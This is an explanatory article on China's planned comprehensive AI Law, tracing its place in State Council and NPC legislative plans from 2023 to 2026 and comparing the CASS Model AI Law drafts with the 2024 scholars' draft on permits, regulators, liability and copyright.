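# China's planned comprehensive AI Law and the debate over whether to pass one

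## The AI Law on China's official agenda, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would prepare an Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法), which would be the first Chinese national law devoted to AI as a whole. As of early December 2026, the government has not published a draft and China has not enacted the law. Regulators meanwhile govern AI through narrower rules on particular techniques and services. Officials and legal scholars disagree about whether and when China should add a single law covering all sectors.

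Most of what outsiders know about the law's progress comes from yearly legislative plans and short remarks at press conferences. They therefore have to judge that progress largely from small differences in wording and the kind of commitment each document contains.

### How a Chinese law is made

Most bills on economic and technical subjects start in a ministry. It drafts the text, consults the other departments whose powers it affects, and sends it to the Ministry of Justice, which can return a weak draft or, for urgent projects, organise the drafting itself. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular carrying its legislative plan for that year, describes this process. The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. Committees of the legislature and bodies such as the Supreme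 People's Court can also lead the drafting of a law.

The full NPC meets once a year, in March, and passes few laws. NPC Observer (2023), a website that tracks the legislature, noted that the full NPC had legislated every year since 2015 but in only five of the first fourteen years of the century. The Standing Committee meets between those sessions and passes most laws, usually after two or three readings. It publishes most drafts for public comment. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, its chairman, Zhao Leji (2026), reported that draft laws received 364,000 public comments in 2025.

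Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass laws, which outrank the State Council's administrative regulations. Those regulations outrank departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue themselves. A departmental rule may not contradict a law or an administrative regulation. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the Administrative Penalty Law lets a ministry impose only warnings, public criticism and capped fines. The Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new kinds of permits through departmental rules.

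China's best-known AI rules all have this lowest rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with other ministries. The provisions on recommendation algorithms have been in force since March 2022, those on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as face swaps and cloned voices) since January 2023, and the interim measures on generative AI services since 15 August 2023. *Forum* (2023), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, described the generative AI rules as building on existing laws, as rules of this rank must.

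Every spring, the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a legislative work plan. The State Council's plan lists bills it intends to submit that year, each with a named drafting ministry, and bills it is "preparing to submit" (预备提请), which have no named drafter or date. The Standing Committee's plan lists bills already under review, bills due for a first reading, and preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024) calls the preparatory projects "backup projects" and says the legislature will probably enact them eventually but is unlikely to take them up that year.

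None of these lists is binding. The Standing Committee also adopts a plan for each five-year term, and NPC Observer (2023), which translated the current one, describes such plans as guidelines that the legislature can adjust. Both the five-year plans and the State Council's yearly plan need approval from the Communist Party's central leadership. A law's inclusion on a list is therefore good evidence that the leadership has agreed officials should work on it, but does not reliably indicate timing.

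### A draft law in preparation, 2023 and 2024

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for 2023 on 6 June. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills for submission that year and another 34 in preparation. The "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案) is 25th of the 34.

Some press reports overstated what this meant. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said a draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more accurate, with the phrase "preparing a draft". The progress of the other 33 bills gives some indication of how likely a listed bill was to become law. By March 2026, at least seven had passed, including a national parks law and a hazardous chemicals safety law. The State Council's 2026 plan listed nine more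 as still in preparation, including a telecommunications law and a consumption tax law.

The legislature never gave the AI Law a project of its own. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) names ten new laws among the Standing Committee's 25 backup projects for 2023, and none concerns AI. The five-year plan of September 2023, which covers the term ending in 2028, has no AI Law among its 130 titled projects either. AI appears only in a clause after the 79 projects of the top category. In that clause, the Standing Committee reserved the right to schedule unlisted bills that carry out decisions of the Party's Central Committee, and gave "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" as one possible purpose. The clause gave AI a way onto the agenda that topics in the plan's lowest category, such as data ownership, lacked.

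In 2024 the two bodies continued to use different wording. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024) lists 39 bills for review and 23 titled backup projects, followed by a clause on "legislative projects" in areas including online governance and the healthy development of AI. For all the preparatory items, "the relevant parties" are to continue research and drafting, with deliberation to follow "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议). NPC Observer's rule of thumb that backup projects mostly pass in the end applies better to the titled bills than to this clause, because the clause names subject areas and no specific bills.

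The State Council released its own plan on 9 May (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). The plan listed the draft AI Law for a second year, again only as a preparatory item, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump repeated the previous year's misreading and told clients that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024. It also noted that the draft was "not available to the public".

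That July, Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave the fullest official account of timing at an internet law conference in Beijing. Wang described a phased approach. According to Geopolitechs' summary, officials and courts would first extend existing law through interpretation. Local governments or the State Council would make rules for specific applications, as they had for connected vehicles. For urgent problems, the legislature would pass short, targeted statutes or amend existing ones. A general AI law would address legal questions common to the whole field. Geopolitechs concluded that enactment was at least two to three years away, and so far that forecast has held.

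### What changed in 2025

The State Council published its 2025 plan in mid-May. The annex lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, but the AI Law is in neither group. The only remaining reference is a short sentence in the body of the plan, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The State Council had previously named a draft law, but now referred only to a subject area, in wording closer to the legislature's.

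The AI Law was taken off the preparatory list, while the telecommunications law and the consumption tax law stayed on it even though they were no nearer to a first reading. This suggests that the government chose to drop the AI Law.

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), which its leaders settled in April, repeats the previous year's phrase on AI and the instruction to research and draft. The State Council also told departments in its 2025 plan to keep studying legislative projects that had not made the list. In August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy, titled in translation *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Geopolitechs, in a summary written the night the opinions appeared, listed advancing AI legislation among their governance measures.

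The pharmacists law, next to the AI Law on the 2023 list, is a useful comparison. It too was missing from the State Council's list in 2025, and from the Standing Committee's in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 both bodies listed it again. A bill can leave the plans and come back, so absence for a year is weak evidence that officials have abandoned it. (The State Council also marked its published 2025 plan as abridged, so the public text may not be the whole of it.)

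"Demoted" therefore fits better than "dropped". The 2025 documents show that Beijing had not given up legislating on AI, but the State Council may have put the single statute aside for the time being. The surviving sentence mentions "legislative work" on AI, which can mean amending other statutes, as the legislature did when it put AI provisions into the Cybersecurity Law later that year. Delegates to the NPC kept proposing an AI Law, but *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, by NPC Observer founder Changhao Wei, found no meaningful update on it in the year-end reports of the committees that handled such proposals.

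### Faster words in 2026, and no bill

At the NPC session in March 2026, Zhao named more than thirty laws that the Standing Committee would write or revise during the year. AI was not among them, but Zhao then promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, found one small change from the 2025 report, a separate sentence for AI, and no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent. Government ministers sounded keener at the same session. In its own report, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, called for progress on AI-related legislation, and the justice minister, He Rong, pledged to speed up research and legislation in the field.

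The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), finalized on 20 April, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading. AI again appears in the last clause of the preparatory section, in the same words as in 2024, now alongside agricultural support and online violence. The Standing Committee always allows itself to take up unlisted bills that serve the Party's decisions. In a change that could matter, the 2026 plan adds "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology, to the reasons for doing so.

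The State Council's plan followed on 11 May, and its wording did change. The preface promises that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It also promises better legislation on what AI systems depend on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and rules for important uses. The plan then lists 14 bills for submission, each with its drafting ministry, and 28 more in preparation, but none of the 42 is an AI law.

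The preface sets out the leadership's general direction for departments, while the list of 14 assigns work for the year. The 2026 plan required the Ministry of Water Resources to produce a revised Water Law, but it gave no ministry a comparable duty to produce an AI Law. Unlisted bills can still go forward, because the plan ends with a residual category for urgent projects, including those that develop new productive forces, and for anything else the Party's Central Committee assigns. The Patriotic Education Law, for example, was in none of the previous legislature's plans when it appeared on the 2023 agenda for a first reading. Legislative staff had already begun drafting it with Party bodies.

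Officials then repeated the promise in stronger terms. On 27 May, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, said that the government would speed up its study and advancement of comprehensive AI legislation (Ji, 2026, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*). On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that the commission would speed up the legislative process of "the AI Law" (Securities Times, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). That title had been missing from the State Council's lists since 2025. Jiang presented this as part of balancing development and security.

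The legislature's agenda did not change to match. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) on the Standing Committee's August session describes bills on subjects from healthcare security to cross-border corruption. None is an AI law, although the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that she wanted it to supply the main framework (literally the "four beams and eight pillars") of a system of AI laws and regulations, and that the government would at the same time speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin added that China still had no dedicated national AI legislation.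 Three days later the Standing Committee closed its next session without passing an AI statute. It did pass laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). As of early December, Wang's remarks appear to be the latest official statement on timing.

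The NDRC could plausibly lead the drafting of the AI Law, since it drafts bills in other fields, including the tendering and price law revisions in the 2026 plan. But no published plan assigns it the AI Law, and only the leaders of the NPC Standing Committee can put a bill on that body's agenda, so the NDRC's statements alone do not place the law there. Those leaders last addressed the law formally in the preparatory clause of April.

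No official text has accompanied the statements. The Standing Committee normally publishes a bill after its first reading, and an AI Law has not had one. An internal draft may well exist, since the State Council twice listed a "draft" by name, but such a listing can refer to a text that officials have yet to write. Academics wrote the detailed versions in circulation, and two groups of them had published competing drafts by 2024 (McLellan, Leung and Qu, *Regulating AI in China*, 2024).

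### What the official phrases commit the government to

English-language reports often render all of these statements as plans for "an AI law". The Chinese wordings differ in how much they promise.

| Chinese wording | Meaning | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能法草案 | draft Artificial Intelligence Law | State Council plans, 2023 and 2024 |
| 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 | legislative projects in areas such as the healthy development of AI | NPC Standing Committee plans, 2024 to 2026 |
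| 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 | advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI | State Council plan, 2025 |
| 人工智能健康发展综合性立法 | comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | Ministry of Justice, May 2026 |
| 人工智能法的立法进程 | the legislative process of the AI Law | NDRC, July 2026 |
| 人工智能基础性综合性立法 | foundational, comprehensive AI legislation | NDRC, November 2026 |

The title "AI Law" (人工智能法) refers to one statute, and its final character, 法, marks the kind of law that the NPC or its Standing Committee passes.

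The phrase "legislation for the healthy development of AI" leaves open what form the legislation would take. It could mean several narrow statutes, a package of amendments, or a State Council regulation. "Legislation" (立法) is a broad word in Chinese administrative usage, and the State Council's "legislative" plans cover its own regulations as well as bills for the legislature. "Healthy development" is a stock official phrase for growth that stays orderly and within the rules.

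Adding "comprehensive" (综合性) narrows this considerably, because it suggests an instrument that applies across sectors. "Foundational" (基础性) suggests a framework that narrower rules would rest on, much as Wang Hongyu described in 2024, and that leaves much of the detail to other rules. Together the two adjectives describe something very like the AI Law, but they do not specify its title or rank.

Such a phrase can turn into a bill, as happened with finance. In its 2024 plan, the Standing Committee called for research into a "comprehensive law" on finance in the same sentence that mentioned AI. A year later, both bodies listed the Financial Law by name as a bill, with four financial regulators as its drafters. That is encouraging for supporters of an AI Law, but the phrase for finance was "comprehensive law" (综合性法律), which already specified a statute, whereas officials have spoken of "comprehensive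 legislation" on AI. The Financial Law was also still waiting for its first reading when the 2026 plans came out.

The Standing Committee's leaders have approved each of its last three plans in principle in December and settled the final text the following April. The AI Law could next appear under its own name, as the Financial Law did, in the plan for 2027.

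## The Model AI Law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

In mid-August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing, published the first detailed text to follow the State Council's 2023 announcement. It was version 1.0 of what the team called a model law (示范法), with 73 articles in seven chapters. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, led the team, which was carrying out a CASS research project on the state of AI ethics review and regulation in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, arranged the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

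The text is a proposal with no official standing. Its drafters offered it as a reference for legislators and said from the start that they expected to revise it. Graham Webster, who introduced DigiChina's forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* in August 2023, pointed out that such drafts have a mixed record. Some feed directly into the official bill. But another CASS team drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who helped to draft the Model AI Law's third version, are more optimistic. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, cites the same personal information law as an example of experts shaping legislation.

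The drafting group has grown since 2023. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Those advisers could pass the draft's ideas to officials, but the government has not published a bill, so nobody outside it can check which ideas officials have adopted.

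### The permit system

Version 1.0 centers on a negative list, a tool Chinese officials already use for foreign investment. Activities on the list need a permit, while other activities face lighter formalities.

Under Article 23, the national AI regulator would lead the drafting of the list and update it periodically. It would weigh a product's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or misused it. This test omits harm from a system's own mistakes, which is odd because much of the rest of the text deals with errors and bias. The draft names no product or capability that belongs on the list. Article 73 only requires the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect.

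Anyone who wants to develop or provide a listed product must first get a permit, but users do not need one. Article 24 covers research and development, so a company would need a permit before it began building a listed system, even if it did not yet plan to sell it. Article 25 restricts permits to legal persons established in China whose main person in charge is a Chinese citizen. A foreign company would have to work through a Chinese subsidiary headed by a Chinese citizen, and an individual programmer could not apply.

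Applicants must also have specialist staff for quality control, safety, human oversight and compliance. They need working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, as well as technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds. Article 26 lists the documents that prove they meet these requirements, including a safety assessment report and a catalogue of technical files.

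The national regulator decides whether to grant a permit. Article 27 gives it ten working days to check the papers and 45 days from accepting the application to decide, or 55 if its head approves an extension. It must explain any refusal in writing. Each permit has a fixed duration and scope, and Article 29 requires the holder to apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. The regulator can suspend a permit after a major security incident, or after repeated incidents or penalties, and can then revoke it if the holder fails to fix the problems.

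A provider whose product is not on the list can launch it before filing. Article 44 gives the provider ten working days from launch to submit its contact details, the product's name and area of application, the types of algorithm it uses and a safety self-assessment. The authority then issues a filing number, which the provider must display. A developer that provides nothing to others does not have to file.

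Departmental rules could not create such permits, so the system would need a law or at least a State Council regulation. Zhou Hui similarly argues that China's existing AI rules rank too low to give regulators enough scope or tools, in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), a set of short essays by Yang Jianjun and other scholars.

### One regulator among many

Article 12 would make a new National AI Office responsible for both developing and regulating AI, with AI authorities under it in the provinces and larger cities. Article 51 would let the office write rules, organise standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject.

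Mingli Shi, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubted that creating an office would be enough. The Personal Information Protection Law already gives the Cyberspace Administration a coordinating role in privacy, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and sector regulators still share the work. Shi argued that the new office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies.

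Version 1.0 partly meets the first condition, because the office can investigate and impose fines. It does little to meet the second, because Article 12 leaves other departments, including military ones, to act within their existing responsibilities, and developers would still undergo security reviews, safety evaluations and ethics reviews under other national rules. Qiheng Chen thought that nobody could define the office's remit without first settling which harms from AI existing law does not cover. In version 2.0 the drafters kept the single regulator, set out its duties more systematically and added a committee of AI ethics experts. In describing that version, Zhou Hui mentions no powers that other agencies would lose.

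### Duties, support and penalties

The draft divides duties between developers, who build AI systems, and providers, who offer them commercially or to the public. Both must test for security risks before release, repair flaws, guard against harmful bias and keep records for tracing faults. Providers have most of the remaining duties. They must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and, if users ask, explain decisions that strongly affect individuals' rights. They must also keep automatic logs and audit their data, models and outputs at least every two years.

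Developers must help providers meet these duties, for instance by sharing risk records, though trade secrets are protected. Chen considered this an advance on the 2023 generative AI measures, which treat a company that builds a model and one that sells a service based on it as the same kind of provider. A developer could no longer use a contract or a claim of commercial secrecy to escape responsibility.

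Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. They must:

- run systems for managing security risks, the model and its data;
- write fair rules for companies that use the model, and not abuse a dominant market position;
- help those companies comply, and cut off any that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a yearly social responsibility report.

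Several of these duties closely follow Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to the largest internet platforms. The drafters evidently saw foundation models as similar gatekeepers. But they did not define "foundation model", so a small university model might be subject to the same duties as a leading commercial one.

Chapter 2 covers support for the industry. The state would supply public computing power, open more public data, support AI degrees and steer investment funds toward core technologies. Article 22 encourages government bodies and state-owned companies to try AI first and to give priority to buying safe and reliable products. Most of these clauses use words like "support" or "encourage" without setting a sum or a deadline. The regulatory testing scheme in Article 56 is more concrete and would let companies try products under supervision, with reduced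 liability.

Under Article 61, most violations first lead to a warning, an order to correct the problem and confiscation of illegal gains. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum rises to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each. Working without a required permit also carries a fine of up to 4% of revenue. But under Article 69, a company can escape administrative punishment if evaluators find that its compliance programme works, and prosecutors can consider that finding when deciding whether to bring criminal charges.

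Some of the cross-references in this chapter are wrong. Article 63 sets penalties for permit violations but cites Article 32, which concerns questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit duty. The general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, so it omits the duty in Article 33 to test before release and includes the regulator's own duties in Article 51. These errors are probably left over from an earlier numbering. Legislators could easily fix them, but as written the draft has no clear penalty for skipping safety tests.

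### Example: a general-purpose model for hospitals

A Chinese company might train a general-purpose model on web text and books, then sell it to hospitals to summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses. The Chinese text of Article 71 defines developers as those who engage *only* (仅) in research and development. Read literally, this would make a company that also sells its model a provider alone, exempt from the foundation-model duties. The drafters can hardly have intended that, so we assume that the company is both developer and provider and that both sets of duties apply.

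Before training, the company checks the negative list. If the list covers large general-purpose models, the company needs a permit before it starts. If the list covers only medical AI, the company can train the general model without a permit and apply for one when it begins adapting the model for hospitals. The company cannot tell from Version 1.0 which case applies, and needing a permit before training could delay the whole project.

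**Collecting data and training.** Article 14 requires respect for intellectual property and personal information. Article 10 commits the state only to exploring intellectual property rules suited to AI. Version 1.0 therefore gives the company no right to copy books without permission, and existing copyright law would decide whether it may. The company must also take steps against bias when it selects and labels data, and manage risks throughout training.

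Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, completes the safety evaluation and ethics review that other national rules require, and sets up an outside supervisory body.

**Selling to hospitals.** If the product is not on the list, the company files within ten working days of launch. If it is on the list, the permit must cover provision as well as development, and Article 50 requires that humans can intervene or take over at any time. In both cases the company must explain the model's purpose and basic workings to users. Article 36 of the draft gives users the right to an explanation. The user here is the hospital, so a patient whose diagnosis the model influenced would have that right only if they also used the system. If the hospital offered the model to the public as a chatbot, it would become a provider, with its own filing and audit duties.

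If a security incident occurs while the product is in service, the company must act at once and report to the regulator. It must also tell the hospitals, unless its measures effectively prevent real harm to them. If the fault arose during development, Article 34 requires the company to warn other providers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. A listed model would also need a new permit after any upgrade that changed its risks, which could be a heavy burden for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

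When a patient is harmed, Article 66 requires the company to pay compensation if it failed in its duties under the law, unless it can prove it was not at fault. This helps the patient, who would otherwise struggle to prove what went wrong inside the model. If the company did everything the draft required, it is not liable under Article 66, and the patient would have to rely on general tort law. The article covers only developers and providers, so the hospital's liability as a user would also depend on other law.

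### What changed in later versions

The CASS team released version 1.1, a light update, on 7 September 2023. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) describes it as dealing with safety and the distribution of responsibilities. Version 2.0, dated 16 April 2024, made larger changes. It kept permits for listed activities but reduced filing requirements for everything else. Providers would have to file only if they had more than a certain number of users, and pure developers would not have to file at all. Zhou Hui gave the cost of reviews and permits as the reason, and argued that regulators could control the main risks without putting the same burden on everyone.

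The drafters also decided against finer grades of risk because they feared that unclear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise compliance costs while the technology was changing so fast. The same objection applies to their own list. In the forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI had called the draft "hazy" on which capabilities counted as high-risk and on how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Shi had warned that a long, broad or vague list might still hold back the technology. Zhou Hui's explanation of version 2.0 gives no clearer criteria. Small providers benefit from the filing threshold only once they know that they are off the list.

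Chen also criticized Version 1.0 for not treating open-source models separately, since their makers are often researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work. Version 2.0 did more to address this criticism. It allows those who offer AI free and open-source to have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions, and encourages government bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards.

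Version 2.0 also added measures meant to speed up development, including tax credits for spending on AI safety and special zones where cities would have more freedom to make their own AI rules. Zhou Hui also called for statutory licensing and fair use in training. A statutory licence lets a company use a work without permission if it pays, while fair use requires neither permission nor payment. Either would remove much of the hospital company's legal uncertainty about training on books.

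*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept the negative list and added more help for small and medium-sized companies. It also added a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, which they presented as a way to balance innovation with accountability when it is uncertain what caused a harm or who was responsible. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated academic proposal, probably the same text, that includes fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and recommendations on the risks of AI in medicine and finance. If fair use covers only open-source models, a hospital supplier with a closed model would not benefit from it.

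Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, had pointed out that companies already have filings, security assessments and contracts built around data protection law. The Model AI Law would add a second set, with roles that do not match the existing ones. The new versions address this problem only in part. Zhou Hui suggested lighter personal-information duties for companies developing foundation models. Version 3.0 requires officials to assess whether new and existing legal instruments suit AI as it develops, which could expose conflicts with data protection law but would not resolve them.

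The writer Johanna Costigan viewed the draft more favorably than the other contributors did and praised its attention to present-day problems. But she noted that it would make AI development more transparent to the party-state, and perhaps not to the public. Version 3.0 partly addresses this concern by protecting whistleblowers and giving end users new rights.

Overall, the revisions made the text more favourable to industry, and Wang and colleagues describe the change from 1.0 to 2.0 as a turn to "pro-innovation incentives". They still class the Model Law as more centralised and precautionary than the rival scholars' draft of March 2024, which has no negative list.

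## The 2024 scholars' draft and the 2026 Zhejiang University proposal

Seven scholars published a rival to the Model AI Law on 16 March 2024. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law is listed first among the drafters. Five others teach at universities in Beijing, Xi'an, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles in nine chapters and leaves the date of entry into force blank.

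The title caused some confusion abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the text in May 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, with an introduction that called it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". Readers who knew that the State Council had listed a draft AI Law could easily mistake this for the official bill. The Chinese subtitle, 学者建议稿, means a draft suggested by scholars, and AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), labels it correctly. Six of the seven drafters also contributed to the essays by Yang and colleagues, as did Zhou Hui, who leads the Model AI Law. The journal's editors introduced both the scholars' draft and the Model AI Law as suggested drafts.

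### Scope and critical AI

Article 2 covers AI activities in mainland China. It also covers activities elsewhere, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, that "may affect" China's national security or public interests, or the rights of people and organisations there. The Model AI Law has almost the same clause. Nearly any popular foreign model may affect somebody in China, so the draft could in principle cover most of them. Enforcement would be harder, because the draft does not make foreign companies appoint a representative in China, as the Personal Information Protection Law does, and a company with no Chinese business has little to fear from a fine.

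Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. The open-source exclusion has no size limit, so a company could release a very large open-source model free of charge and have none of the draft's duties, however many people used it. The drafters may not have intended this, since Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from one liability rule, which would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded them all.

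Everything else falls under a grading system based on AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm it could cause. Unlike the Model AI Law's test for its negative list, this one also covers harm from a system's own mistakes. Article 50 places four kinds of AI in the top rank, "critical AI":

- AI in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids;
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity;
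- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- anything else that laws or State Council regulations add.

The draft gives no figures for foundation models. Regulators would identify critical systems and publish the results, and a provider would have seven working days from receiving notice to register on a national platform. The draft does not require the provider to stop operating in the meantime.

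Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security department, name the person in charge, assess risks at least once a year, and report the results. They would also have to warn users of risks, give them the means to supervise the system, and prepare an emergency plan. Regulators would carry out random inspections, bring in outside auditors when necessary, and hold regular drills.

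Developers and providers of ordinary AI have duties too. Article 42 requires every developer and provider to assess bias, security and effects on the public before release. They must repeat the assessment after significant changes and keep the reports for three years. Article 48 requires providers to put hidden identifiers in AI-generated content and to add visible labels if the content might confuse the public.

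Article 77 adds duties for developers of 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either human-level "artificial general intelligence" or general-purpose AI. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields. Developers must use "value alignment" techniques to keep a system's behaviour in line with human values, and report regular safety assessments to regulators. Today's leading chatbots probably meet the Article 94 definition, so these duties might apply immediately.

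### Users' rights

The draft has a chapter on users' rights, Articles 32 to 40. Providers must tell users what a product does and what its limits and risks are. Under Article 35, anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it made again with a human taking part. This also protects people who don't use the system themselves, such as job applicants and patients. Article 37 bars employers from punishing or dismissing workers on the basis of AI alone. If a provider refuses or ignores a request under this chapter, the person can sue.

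### Copyright in training data and output

Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose or function, does not affect the work's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Developers would also have to mark the source conspicuously.

CSET interprets this as allowing training on copyrighted material "in most cases". That is plausible for most text, since a language model rarely serves the same purpose as a novel. It is less clear for an image model that competes with the illustrators whose work it was trained on. Marking sources would also be very difficult for a model trained on billions of web pages, and the draft does not specify where the marks should go.

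Article 24 would not let copyright owners opt out. Some Chinese books now carry a printed warning against use in AI training, according to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). Such a warning would not by itself stop a developer who met the conditions.

The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that the Copyright Law still has no clause on AI training. The 2023 generative AI measures require providers to respect intellectual property, but they are only a departmental rule. Zeng said courts can use them to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as a direct basis for finding infringement. The Copyright Law allows only other laws and State Council regulations to add exceptions, so a ministry could not issue a provision like Article 24.

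Article 36 keeps the existing tests in copyright and patent law for AI-assisted output. Protection depends on how much the user contributed to the final result, and only a person or organisation can hold the rights. The user must disclose whether AI produced most of the content. The provider and user can agree on who owns the output, but the user owns it if there is no clear agreement.

### Who pays for harm

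The rules on liability depend on each party's role and on the rank of the system:

- The provider of ordinary AI pays if it breached its duties under the law.
- The provider of critical AI pays unless it proves that it was not at fault.
- A user at fault pays, and a developer or provider that breached its own duties bears a corresponding share.
- When someone builds an illegal product on a foundation model, that person or company is liable. The foundation model's provider shares the liability if it knew or should have known and did nothing.

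Wang and colleagues say the presumption of fault for critical AI falls on developers, but Article 85 names only providers. When a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, Article 87 requires the provider to act once the victim notifies it, for instance by blocking prompts or closing the user's account.

The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, who heads an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, explained that the opinions make liability depend on fault and give relief to open-source developers. This is close to the scholars' rule for ordinary AI. The courts can't adopt the scholars' rule for critical AI on their own, because the Civil Code lets them presume fault only where a law provides for it.

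### The hospital supplier under this draft

The company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to hospitals could start work without checking a list or applying for a permit. It could train on books without permission if it met the conditions of Article 24. Regulators would probably class its product as critical because it affects patients' lives. If a later upgrade changed the risks, the company would repeat its own risk assessment and could keep selling, whereas the Model AI Law would require a new permit for a listed product.

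Article 72 lets doctors use the model's suggestions only as a reference. A patient could demand an explanation directly from the company, whereas version 1.0 of the Model AI Law gives that right only to users, which in this case means the hospital.

Under the scholars' draft, the hospital would be liable for its own fault if a patient were harmed, whereas the Model AI Law leaves the hospital's liability to other law. The company would be worse off in one respect than under the Model AI Law, which makes it pay only if it breached a duty. As a provider of critical AI under the scholars' draft, it would have to prove that it was not at fault, even if the patient could not point to any breach. If regulators had not yet classed the product as critical, the patient might still have to show a breach, because the draft does not settle whether a court could class it as critical itself.

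### How the two drafts compare

| | Model AI Law | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Needed before developing or providing anything on the negative list | None created; critical AI registers after regulators identify it |
| Regulator | A new national AI office, alongside existing agencies | Existing agencies, with a coordination mechanism |
| Copyright in training | Existing law in version 1.0; later proposals for fair use | No permission or payment needed if the use meets three conditions |
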